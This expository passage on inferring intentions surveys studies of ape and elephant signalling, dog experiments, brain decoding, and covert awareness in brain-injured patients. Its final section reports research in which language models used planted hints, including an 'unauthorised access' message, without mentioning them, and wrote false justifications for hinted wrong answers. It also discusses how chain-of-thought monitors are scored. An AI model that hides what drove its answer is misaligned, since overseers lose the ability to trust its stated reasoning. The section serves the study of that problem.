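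The louder calls appeared to depend on who was in the audience. Newcomers joined the group 39 times after the snake appeared, giving 87 pairs of a newcomer and a chimpanzee that had already seen the snake. The louder calls increased after the arrival in nine of these pairs, and an increase was more likely when the newcomer was the caller's friend. The caller's distance from the snake made no detectable difference. Chimpanzees were also more likely to look at another chimpanzee just before a bout of louder calls than before soft huus. These findings suggest that the calls were directed at other chimpanzees, but there were only nine increases, and a friend's arrival may itself excite the caller.

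The best evidence that the callers had a goal is when they stopped calling. Schel and colleagues counted a chimpanzee as safe if it was more than ten metres from the snake, up a tree or behaving as if it knew about the snake. For the typical caller, the others were all safe 100% of the time in the ten seconds after the last call of a bout, compared with 40% during the rest of the encounter. Callers were no more likely to be moving away from the snake themselves when they stopped. So the others' safety predicted when the calling ended better than the caller's own retreat did.

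However, a caller's fear may fade in the minutes it takes the others to notice the snake, and whether the caller moves away is only a rough measure of its fear. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping one chimpanzee unaware of the snake for longer in some trials. The analysis also combined all three kinds of call, including the soft huus that chimpanzees made when alone.

Schel and colleagues conclude that alarm huus and waa barks meet the standard for first-order intention that researchers apply to gestures, while soft huus probably begin as a startled reaction. They leave open whether a caller makes the louder calls to warn its friends or to get them to come and support it.

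### Apples out of reach

With captive animals, researchers can decide beforehand what the animal will have reason to ask for. Eleuteri and colleagues worked with 17 savannah elephants in Zimbabwe that roam freely by day and train daily with handlers. A helper put a tray of six apples and an empty tray out of a tethered elephant's reach. An experimenter gave the elephant three apples, then stood between the trays and faced the elephant for 40 seconds. The experimenter next gave it the three remaining apples, one of them, or the empty tray, and stood facing it for another 40 seconds before leaving it alone with the trays for 40 more. Each elephant experienced all three outcomes, on different days.

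The elephants made 313 gestures of 38 types, such as reaching or flinging the trunk towards the experimenter. Half of the types came from only one elephant each. Twelve gestures were towards the tray of apples and none were towards the empty tray.

After the experimenter left, only one elephant gestured, and only once. This meets the test for an audience, although the experimenter's departure always came last, when some elephants may have given up. In an earlier experiment at one of the same sites, elephants made more visual gestures when a person faced them than when she faced away or was absent, which makes giving up less likely to be the whole explanation. A learned rule about faces could still explain that earlier result.

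The results for persistence were mixed. Elephants made about two and a half times as many gestures after receiving one apple as after receiving all three. But after the empty tray they made only about a third more than after all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eleuteri and colleagues had predicted that the elephants would persist in both cases, and suggest that the elephants took the empty tray to mean that the feeding was over or that the experimenter was refusing, because handlers usually ignore their begging and tell them to stop.

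That may be right, but the researchers proposed it to explain a result they had not predicted. The elephants could also have followed a simpler rule, such as gesturing when food has just arrived and more is in sight. Only the delivery of a single apple met both conditions. After the empty tray, three apples were still in sight but none had just arrived, and after the full delivery, none were left on the tray.

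The elephants partly met the test for elaboration. They used new types of gesture more after receiving the empty tray than after receiving all the apples, but there was no reliable difference between the empty tray and the single apple. Changing gestures after a complete failure suggests that they noticed whether a gesture had worked, though frustration might also make them try more things.

Outcome devaluation could help separate requests from general excitement. Once full of apples, an elephant that is asking for food should gesture more towards another food it likes.

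### Working out what a gesture is for

In the wild, researchers have to infer an animal's goal from the response that ends its signalling. In the method described in *Are ape gestures like words?* (Hobaiter, Graham and Byrne, 2022), observers record each use of a gesture, how the other animal's behaviour then changes, and whether the signaller stops and seems satisfied. If it does, they call the change an "apparently satisfactory outcome". After many uses of the same gesture, they can see which outcomes recur. In one community in the Budongo Forest, a big, loud scratch apparently meant "let's groom" when the chimpanzees were grooming and "follow me" when they were travelling.

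This approach distinguishes a signal's function from its meaning. A female chimpanzee's sexual swelling has a function whether or not she intends anything by it. Fröhlich, Aychet and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing flexibility in meaning and context in non‐human communication* that if she moves to show the swelling to a male who is watching, the display also has a meaning, which is the response she wants from him.

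*Great ape communication as contextual social inference* (Bohn, Liebal and colleagues, 2022) models the role of context with the same Bayesian rule that Baker and colleagues used to infer goals. The gesture and facial expression supply the likelihood, and the situation and the two animals' relationship supply the prior. The model predicted the outcomes of interactions between semi-wild chimpanzees well. However, it describes how the receiver could interpret a signal, and assumes that the sender has an intention for the receiver to infer.

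The inference becomes circular if we use the same stopping point both to identify the goal and to show that the animal had one. Suppose one chimpanzee waves an arm at another until the other walks away. We infer that it wanted the other to leave, and then say that it persisted until it got what it wanted. But all signalling stops eventually, and something will usually have happened just before, so if we call that the goal, almost any animal that signals will seem to have persisted until it reached its goal.

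Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for outcomes that recur and excluding implausible ones. For example, *Elephant gestural communication during agonistic interactions* (Eleuteri, Letrari and colleagues, 2026) does not count an aggressive reaction as the signaller's goal. This is sensible, but it depends on the researchers' own view of what an elephant would want. A better safeguard is to infer the goal from one set of encounters and use it to predict the animal's behaviour in others. If a gesture means "groom me", a chimpanzee that gets food instead should keep gesturing, unless it now prefers to eat.

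Hobaiter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect only requests for a change in behaviour. An ape commenting on a good fig tree would not be trying to produce any particular response, and one that meant "keep grooming me" would be satisfied if nothing changed. The method can also miss distant goals. A male chimpanzee may gesture to a female until she follows him away from the group, then mate with her hours or days later. He stops gesturing when she follows him, but he may also have been asking to mate.

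### Changing what another animal knows

An animal could do everything described so far because it wanted others to act in a certain way, without considering what they knew. This is first-order intention, and the evidence for it is strongest in ape gestures. Apes use more than 80 types of gesture, often use one gesture for several purposes or several gestures for one purpose, and adjust their gestures to whether the other animal is looking. A single learned cue or state of excitement would not easily produce all of this. Hobaiter and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only first-order intention, although they see hints of second-order intention.

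A 2007 experiment hints that orangutans intend to communicate. Captive orangutans gestured to a person for food. When the person gave them half of the food they wanted, the orangutans tended to repeat their earlier gestures, and when the person gave them the wrong food, they switched to others. They may have recognised that the person had understood them in the first case and misunderstood them in the second. But an animal would behave the same way if it repeated whatever had just brought good food and otherwise tried something else.

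In a 2012 study, wild chimpanzees called more about a model snake when their companions did not know about it. Schel and colleagues object that these callers had only just discovered the snake themselves and may have been more frightened. In another of the study's comparisons, the caller already knew of the snake, and its companions had either seen it or only heard calls about it. Schel and colleagues suggest that companions who had only heard calls may have alarmed the caller by approaching too fast or too confidently, in which case the caller was reacting to their behaviour rather than to what they knew.

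Bonobos also signal differently to a familiar keeper than to a stranger, which may mean they take account of what each person knows. But they may just feel differently about the two people, as *Bonobos modify communication signals according to recipient familiarity* (2015) acknowledges. Researchers still disagree about whether animals signal to change what others know. The 2026 review *Utterance evolution* lists several studies that argue that chimpanzees and bonobos do, while Eleuteri and colleagues, also in 2026, find no conclusive evidence that any animal does.

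Apes seem able to keep track of what others know. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred to go for food that a dominant rival had not seen anyone hide. If the experimenters replaced the rival with another dominant chimpanzee who had seen nothing, the low-ranking one went for the food whether or not the first rival had seen it hidden. But these chimpanzees were competing for food, and they may not use the same knowledge when they signal.

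To test for second-order intention, researchers need to vary what the receiver knows while keeping the receiver's behaviour and the signaller's own knowledge the same. Tomasello describes a study by Karg and colleagues that suggests a way to do this. Chimpanzees first learned that they could see through the screen lid of one box but not through the lid of another. They then watched a human competitor look at the boxes from a new position where both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees. They still acted as if the competitor could see through the screen lid, which they could know only from their earlier experience.

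A similar experiment could use a helper instead of a competitor. The chimpanzee would first learn that one of two screens is transparent from the far side. The helper would then sit behind one of the screens while the chimpanzee watched someone move food to a new hiding place. Afterwards the helper would come out and behave the same way whichever screen she had sat behind. If the chimpanzee directed her to the food more often when the screen had blocked her view, it would be taking her knowledge into account.

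That alone would not show that it wanted to change her knowledge. So in some trials, the chimpanzee would see someone else show the helper where the food was before she was free to fetch it. A chimpanzee that was trying to inform her should stop indicating the place, though it might start begging her to hurry. One that was only trying to make her move should keep indicating it until she did.

### Unwilling or unable

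Experiments on whether animals recognise human intentions, which is a separate question from whether animals intend to communicate, have produced a useful method. When a person tries to open a box and succeeds, an animal that reacts only to the open box may appear to have understood what she was trying to do. Researchers avoid this problem by having a person fail to give the animal food in every test trial, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because she is clumsy or something is in the way.

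Josep Call, Tomasello and colleagues introduced this design for chimpanzees in 2004. A person passed food to a chimpanzee through a hole in a panel, then in some trials stopped and stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. In matching trials, he made similar movements but dropped the food or could not get it through the hole. According to Tomasello's summary, the 12 chimpanzees were impatient when the person was unwilling to give them food and patient when he was unable to.

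*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detailed results were more mixed. Chimpanzees begged and protested more when the experimenter teased them than when an obstacle stopped him, but not significantly more than when he was clumsy. They left sooner when he teased them than when he was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when an obstacle stopped him. Neither measure distinguished teasing from both kinds of inability.

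In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) tried the design with 51 dogs that could walk round a partition to reach the withheld food. On average, the dogs spent 43% of their total waiting time in the trial where the experimenter withheld the food deliberately, 32% in the one where she dropped it and 25% in the one where the gap was blocked. Völter and colleagues point out that the experimenter also said "ha-ha!", "oops!" or "oh!", so the dogs might have responded to her voice.

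Völter and colleagues kept their experimenter silent, with a neutral expression, and stopped the dogs from reaching the food. Each of 48 dogs had twelve 30-second trials: four in which the experimenter teased the dog, four in which she was clumsy, and four in which the holes were blocked. The dogs spent more time away from the panel when she teased them than when she was clumsy, and camera tracking confirmed that they roamed more. But they spent the most time away when the holes were blocked, although she was then trying to feed them. They sat or lay down more during teasing than in either of the other conditions, and this was the only behaviour that matched the difference in her intentions.

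In a second experiment with another 48 dogs, one woman teased each dog and another was clumsy. The dogs again stayed away longer during the teasing. When they could approach either woman afterwards, 47% went to the clumsy one first, and 46% of the time they chose the bowl she pointed to. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The dogs may have needed more experience of the two women, who had both given them the same amount of food between tests. The result provides no evidence that the dogs had formed a lasting view of who was willing to feed them.

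Völter and colleagues say only that the dogs acted as if they understood the intentions. Pet dogs may have learned at home that dropped food often ends up in their mouths, and that food a person snatches away is forbidden. The clumsy experimenter was also pretending. Neither she nor the teasing one intended to hand over the food, so a dog that could read their minds would have treated them alike. The experiment therefore tests whether dogs respond to the usual outward signs of an intention.

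Tomasello describes a further experiment in which the person's movements were also the same in each condition. A person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually rushed to the bucket ahead of him, but they stayed put for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction or if someone had just thrown him a clipboard that fell short there. They seem to have used the earlier event to judge why he was getting up, though the noise or the clipboard might also have distracted them.

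In general, a test of a method for detecting intentions should vary the intention while holding the outcome fixed. If the method has been tested only on people who meant to cause harm and did, and people who meant no harm and caused none, it may have learned to detect harm rather than intention. It should also be tested on people who caused the same harm by accident and people who tried to cause it but failed. As the example of the clumsy experimenter shows, these cases must differ in what people actually intended, not just in how they appeared to behave.

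## Reading intentions from the human brain

A person can decide to do something without showing it. If the decision changes brain activity, a scanner might detect it before the person acts, or even in someone who cannot move or speak. Researchers have tried this with volunteers making secret choices and with unresponsive brain-injured patients.

### Adding or subtracting

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight people to choose secretly between adding and subtracting. Participants lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. When the word "select" appeared, they chose a task and held it in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. They then saw two numbers and, two seconds later, four possible answers: the sum, the difference and two wrong ones. Their answer showed which task they had chosen.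 They picked a wrong answer only about 5% of the time, so they were not pressing buttons at random.

To find out whether scans from the delay also revealed the choice, the researchers trained a classifier, much as others train a probe on a language model's activations. A scan divides the brain into small blocks and gives a number for each. The researchers labelled each training scan "add" or "subtract" according to the answer the person later picked, and the classifier learned a combination of the numbers that separated the two groups. They then tested it on scans it had not seen, because with many blocks and few scans, a classifier can nearly always find some accidental difference between the training groups that will not help it classify new scans.

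Haynes and colleagues repeated this for small regions all over the brain. The most accurate classifier used the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, and was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall activity there was about the same for both choices, so the information was in the pattern of activity. Because the answers appeared in random positions, participants could not plan a finger movement during the delay, so the classifier cannot have been detecting one.

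This shows that brain activity during the delay differed depending on what the person was about to do, but it doesn't show what the difference was. Someone who has chosen subtraction may be silently repeating "minus", and a classifier that detected the word would do just as well. The result also doesn't show that the brain used this pattern to carry out the choice. The 71% is the best result from many regions, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

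Even at face value, an accuracy of 71% means almost three mistakes in every ten trials. Some of these may come from wrong labels rather than from the classifier, because if a participant switched from adding to subtracting at the last moment, the earlier scan would have been mislabelled. A classifier trained on two intentions can also only output one of those two, whatever the person is planning.

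### The same act in a different place

A useful detector would have to recognise an intention outside the situation in which it was trained. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (Uithol, Görgen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 26 people. Each trial showed a photograph of a breakfast or a supermarket, with a sentence describing a situation. One sentence said that the participant had poured some milk and put the lid back on, which suggested putting the carton away. Participants decided whether to open or place the object, looked at an empty screen for six seconds, and then picked "open" or "place". They gave the expected answer 94% of the time.

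The researchers trained classifiers on four of the five sessions and tested them on the remaining one. When the setting and the reason for acting were the same as in training, accuracy was between 54% and 56% in each of four brain areas. The classifiers still worked when the reason was different. When the setting was different, accuracy fell to between 50% and 52% and was not reliably better than guessing in any area.

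Accuracy was so low that even a small drop would remove the effect, so the brain may still represent an intention in partly the same way in both places. A further analysis found only weak to moderate evidence against this possibility. Still, we can't assume that a detector trained at a breakfast table will work in a shop, let alone in a police station.

The classifiers worked across different reasons, but a detector that gives the same answer whatever the person's reason can reveal only what someone is going to do, not why. It might show that the nephew intended to visit his aunt without showing whether he was going for her sake or for the house. Participants also never opened or moved anything. They worked out what would be sensible and pressed a button, so the classifiers may have detected a judgement about the right answer rather than a commitment to act.

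### When an intention begins

Since the 1980s, researchers have asked people to move whenever they like and to use a clock to report when they decided to move. In the physiologist Benjamin Libet's experiments, electrical activity in the brain began to build up about 350 milliseconds before the reported decision. Lavazza (2016) explains in *Free Will and Neuroscience* that many people took this to mean that the brain decides before the person knows, but that later researchers suggested the build-up may partly be random background activity.

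*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (Liljenström, 2021) describes a brain-scanning study that predicted up to ten seconds in advance whether people would press a button with their left or right hand. The predictions were right at most about 60% of the time, which could reflect a slight leaning towards one hand rather than a decision already made.

These comparisons depend on people correctly reporting when they decided, and there is evidence that they do not. In one experiment that Lavazza describes, participants pressed a button and heard a tone 5 to 60 milliseconds later. The longer the delay, the later they reported forming the intention to press, although they had not noticed any delay.

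In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of intention and movement in a paralysed man who had 96 electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that sends commands to the hand. When a decoder, which classified the signals from these electrodes, detected that he was trying to close his hand, a stimulator activated his forearm muscles and closed the hand around a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later. The man watched a clock and reported when he had first intended to move, when his hand had moved or when he had heard the tone. The researchers could also switch off the stimulator, so that he intended to move but his hand stayed still, or use it to close his hand when he had not intended to.

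The researchers used the first moment the decoder's output rose clearly above background noise as its estimate of when an intention began. On average, both this estimate and the man's own reports put the intention about 70 milliseconds before his hand moved, but the two methods gave different times on individual trials. The researchers then looked at trials in which he intended to move but his hand stayed still. When they lined up the recordings by his reports, nerve cells began to fire more strongly an average of 14 milliseconds after the reported intention, a match they consider accurate to within about 120 milliseconds. When they lined up the recordings by the decoder's estimate, the match disappeared.

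So the man's reports seem to have been a better guide to these cells' activity than the decoder was. But he also judged that his hand moved about 455 milliseconds earlier than it did. If he dated his intentions too early by the same amount, the cells began firing more than 400 milliseconds before he felt the intention, which would fit the older experiments better.

His reports also depended on what happened next. When his hand moved, he placed the intention 597 milliseconds before the movement. When the stimulator was off, he placed it 796 milliseconds before his hand would have moved. The difference suggests that he worked out the time of his intention partly from the movement that followed. However, the researchers ran the stimulator-off trials in separate blocks, so he may have come to expect that nothing would happen, which could also explain the difference. All these results come from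 one man with long experience of the implant and may not apply to others.

### Feeling an intention without carrying it out

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the surface of the brain with a weak current to find areas they should avoid damaging. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, used this procedure with seven patients. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel a strong intention to move the left hand, arm or foot, while stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips or talk.

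According to Discover, a researcher asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved. He replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, instead made patients move without being aware of it.

Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, stimulated the brains of patients who were voluntarily turning a handle with their right hand. The patients said "OK" while the movement was going well and "STOP" if they had difficulty. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials the patient kept saying "OK". Stimulating an area that processes touch also stopped the hand, and these patients always noticed. The stimulation might have interfered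 with the patients' speech, so the researchers asked four other patients about the movement just afterwards, and all four said they had carried on normally.

| Stimulation | Did the patient intend to move? | Did the patient move? | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal, weak | Felt an intention | No | Wanting to move |
| Parietal, stronger | Felt an intention | No | Having moved |
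| Premotor, at rest | No | Yes | No awareness of moving |
| Premotor, during a deliberate movement | Yes | Stopped | Still moving |
| Touch area, during a deliberate movement | Yes | Stopped | Having stopped |

A common explanation is that the brain predicts what an intended movement will feel like and compares the prediction with signals from the body. People usually notice a movement going wrong because the two do not match. Strong parietal stimulation may produce the prediction without the movement, so the patient believes he has moved. When premotor stimulation interrupts a deliberate movement, it may also disrupt the comparison, so the patient can rely only on the prediction. The comparison still works when stimulation of the touch area stops the hand.

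A person can therefore be wrong about what they are doing even when they intend to do it. Anscombe's builder knows what his workers have done because he gave the orders, but he would be wrong in the same way if they had stopped work and nobody had told him.

It is less clear that the parietal patients had an intention in the sense of a commitment. The man who wanted to roll his tongue neither decided to do it nor did it. His report was probably grounded, since the current seems to have produced the desire he described, but that desire may have been only an urge. The evidence also comes from very few patients. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one of them had a tumour close to the stimulated area, which may have changed how that part of the brain was organised.

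### Patients who cannot show that they understand

Some people with severe brain injuries do nothing when a doctor asks them to squeeze a hand or look up. They may not understand the request, or they may try to obey but be unable to move. To find out which, researchers ask them to imagine an action, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and look for a change in brain activity. They measure this with functional MRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Patients usually have to keep up the task for minutes, so a real response suggests that they understood the request and chose to cooperate.

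Hearing the instructions might also trigger brain activity in someone who is not following them. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* describes a control for this, in which healthy volunteers hear the same instructions but are asked not to follow them. A good test should find no response in these volunteers.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of these tests, combined results from 353 patients at six centres. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded on functional MRI, EEG or both. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients classed as unconscious on bedside examination.

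The other 112 patients did visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside examination, but only 43 (38%) responded on the brain tests. The tests missed the other 69, so a patient who does not respond on them may still understand what is said. Bodien and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: imagining an action for several minutes takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once, patients' alertness varies, and the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Even among healthy volunteers, the tests had detected responses in only 70% to 100%.

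If the tests also detected only 38% of the patients who could follow commands without showing it, and all 60 responses were real, then about 156 of the 241 patients could follow commands. The 38% almost certainly can't be applied this precisely, because the two groups had different injuries and abilities.

Several findings give reason to doubt that assumption. The proportion of patients with a hidden response ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, though the centres also used different tasks and recruited different patients. Functional MRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Among the silent patients, 46% of those who had both tests responded on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only functional MRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. A second test can detect real responses that the first missed, but it can also add false positives.

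### Recordings with no command

In 2011, researchers reported that three of 16 patients in a vegetative state had imagined movements on request, according to a classifier trained on their EEG. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013), in their *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, found that the statistical test had wrongly treated the trials as independent. If a patient's muscles slowly tense and relax, for example, neighbouring trials will look alike. A classifier may then distinguish a block of "hand" trials from a block of "toe" trials even though the patient has imagined neither movement. When Goldfine and colleagues used a test that did not assume independence, they found no evidence that the three patients had done the task.

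*Covert Consciousness* (2025) proposed a more general check of these analyses by running them on recordings made when nobody gave a command. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues did this in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (November 2026). They rebuilt ten published analyses and applied each to EEG recordings from up to 974 hospital patients as if someone had given commands at the usual times, so any response an analysis detected was a false positive.

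Seven of the analyses found responses in 0% to 6.9% of patients. The other three found far more, and did so again in a new group of patients and in people in a coma after cardiac arrest:

| Analysis | Hospital patients | New hospital patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 test comparing brain rhythms | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| 2026 rule for starting training with a brain-computer interface | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
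| 2018 test of attention to touch | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The three failed for different reasons. The 2011 test, which Goldfine had helped develop, treated measurements taken during the same command as if they were independent, which is close to the mistake he later criticised in others. The 2026 rule took the best result from many settings and moments, and Gorenshtein and colleagues' version of it detected responses in 38% of recordings of random noise. The 2018 test had a low threshold. A patient needed only three correct answers out of ten to pass and, with a one-in-eight chance of guessing each, would do so by luck about 12% of the time.

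Repeating a test made this worse. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran the 2018 test on seven stretches of one recording from each of 639 patients. The share of patients with a detected response rose from 14.1% after one stretch to 62.9% after all seven, because one positive stretch was enough to count as a response.

Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the 2011 test by treating each command as one unit. The corrected test falsely detected responses in 0.8% of new hospital patients and 2.4% of coma patients, and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting. But when other stroke patients imagined moving either the left or the right hand, it distinguished the two in only 4% of them. So the test may detect that someone is engaged in a task without showing that they are imagining the requested movement.

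These percentages are not the tests' false-positive rates in clinical use, which would have to be measured in patients who hear the commands but do not follow them. Gorenshtein and colleagues also had to fill in details that the original publications left out. Their first version of the 2026 rule found responses in 26.5% of one set of recordings, while a second version, written from the same published description, found them in 96%. Adding a check described in the original publication cut the first version's rate among hospital patients from 22.2% to 2.3%. The results therefore do not show which of the original patients, if any, were false positives. They are still relevant to the 2024 cohort, because Bodien and colleagues cite the 2011 test among the EEG methods their centres had tried on healthy volunteers. Some of the 60 hidden responses could be false, though nobody knows how many.

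### What a positive result means for one patient

A family will want to know how likely it is that a patient who tests positive can really follow commands. The answer depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of such patients who can follow commands, sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the test detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other patients in whom it finds a response anyway. Bayes' rule, which the ladder example used to compare goals, combines them:

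P(can follow | positive) = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 silent patients can follow commands. The figures in this example do not describe any particular test. A test with a sensitivity of 38% detects 76 of the 200. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also finds a response in 40 of the other 800, so 76 of its 116 positive results are correct, or 66%. If the false-positive rate is 23%, there are 184 false positives, and 29% of positive results are correct.

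The table shows how the chance that a positive result is correct changes with the other two quantities, keeping the sensitivity at 38%.

| Patients who can follow commands | False-positive rate 1% | 5% | 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 29% | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | 66% | 29% |
| 50% | 97% | 88% | 62% |

In all of these cases, a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. In the example with a 5% false-positive rate, 884 patients test negative, and 124 of them (14%) can follow commands, compared with 20% of all patients tested. A negative result would therefore be a poor reason to withdraw treatment or stop talking to the patient.

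Doctors can repeat the test, but they need to decide beforehand how to count the results. Suppose each patient in the example has two tests and the errors are independent. If one positive result is enough, the tests find 123 of the 200 patients who can follow commands, along with 78 false positives, so a positive finding is correct 61% of the time. If both results must be positive, a positive finding is correct about 94% of the time, but the tests find only 29 of the 200. In practice the errors may not be independent, because muscle tension that caused an error in a patient's first test may well cause one in the second.

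## Comparing what language models say with what they do

Researchers can ask a language model the same question again with a possible influence added or removed, and compare the change in its answer with the reasons it gives. This is close to taking a shopper in the stocking experiment back to the start and letting her choose again with the pairs in a different order, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do.

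### Slipping a model the answer

Miles Turpin and co-authors published the best-known version of this experiment in 2023. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher keeps that case and reads the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model's faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

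In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, which included the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

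| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint | R1 mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25% | 39% |
| The class that includes "unauthorised access" | 41% | 19% |

The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the scores levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another.

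Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned using the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer. The right answer is obesity, but the hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint.

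These tests were artificial, and the questions were easy enough that the models could answer them without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that a model working on a harder task might have to reveal what it is doing.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model can switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. If its first answer was a guess, its second may differ by chance, and in that case the hint had no influence for the model to report.

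Researchers can estimate how many switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint by counting switches to options the hint did not name. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option it did not choose at first. It switches to the hinted option 40 times and to the two remaining options five times each. If switches unrelated to the hint are equally likely to land on any of the other options, about five of the 40 would have happened anyway, and the hint caused about 35. If the model mentioned the hint in 14 of the 40 cases, correcting for this would raise its score from 14 / 40 = 35% to 14 / 35 = 40%.

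Answer changes that the hint didn't cause may not be spread evenly across the options. A model that retries a question may well find the right answer without the hint, so the correction is least reliable when the hint is correct. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, argues that Anthropic's correction may not account for guessing in all cases. METR avoided this problem by using mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and keeping only those that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

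Even if researchers know how often a model picks an option without a hint, they may not know how many answers the hint caused. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that guesses among four options, so it picks each one 25% of the time. When given a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%. It therefore gives the hinted answer 85% of the time, 80% from following the hint and 5% from guessing. The hint caused 80 of every 85 hinted answers, or 94%. But a researcher who sees only the 25% and the 85% can be sure that the hint caused only 60 of every 85, or 71%, and even that assumes the hint never stopped the model from giving an answer it would have given anyway.

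Guan and colleagues therefore use the lower figure to score a monitor. The monitor is usually another language model that checks the first one's output for signs of the influence. In this example, a monitor that flagged 71% of the hinted answers would get the maximum sensitivity score, although it could have missed a quarter of the answers that the hint caused.

Researchers usually also leave it to a language model to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model writes that it should not rely on the hint, argues for another option and then gives the hinted answer. Judges might disagree about whether the model openly used the hint or denied using it.

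### The reason a model gives and the one its choices suggest

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied more ordinary influences than hints, using a method similar to the one Morris and colleagues used on people. They gave models pairs of options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For example, a model might choose between two drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, aiming to improve patients' health over five years. Neither option was better on all four attributes. The model made its choice and said which attribute had mattered most.

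The researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, and each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute (negative if B is better). Each β is the weight the model gives that attribute, and β₀ allows for a general leaning towards whichever option is labelled A.

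Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and has no general leaning. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are equal on everything else. Efficacy contributes 1.5 towards A and safety contributes 2 towards B, so the total is −0.5, which makes p about 38%. The formula predicts that the model will choose B, with safety as the driver, even though the model gives more weight to efficacy in general.

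Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices between drugs, policies and software. The formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for an attribute picked at random. The models' match rate ranged from 37% for one model choosing software to 85% for another choosing policies. But when the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

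In some of the mismatches, either of two attributes would have been a reasonable answer. The model's answer differed from the inferred driver 42% of the time in the quarter of choices where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where the driver was clearest.

The inferred driver could also be wrong, since the formula mispredicts about one choice in five. To check it, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model named, and removed each of the two separately. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes were probably random, because models did not always make the same choice when given the same problem again. But that affects both figures, so the formula was probably the better guide in these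 cases, though the named attribute often seems to have mattered too.

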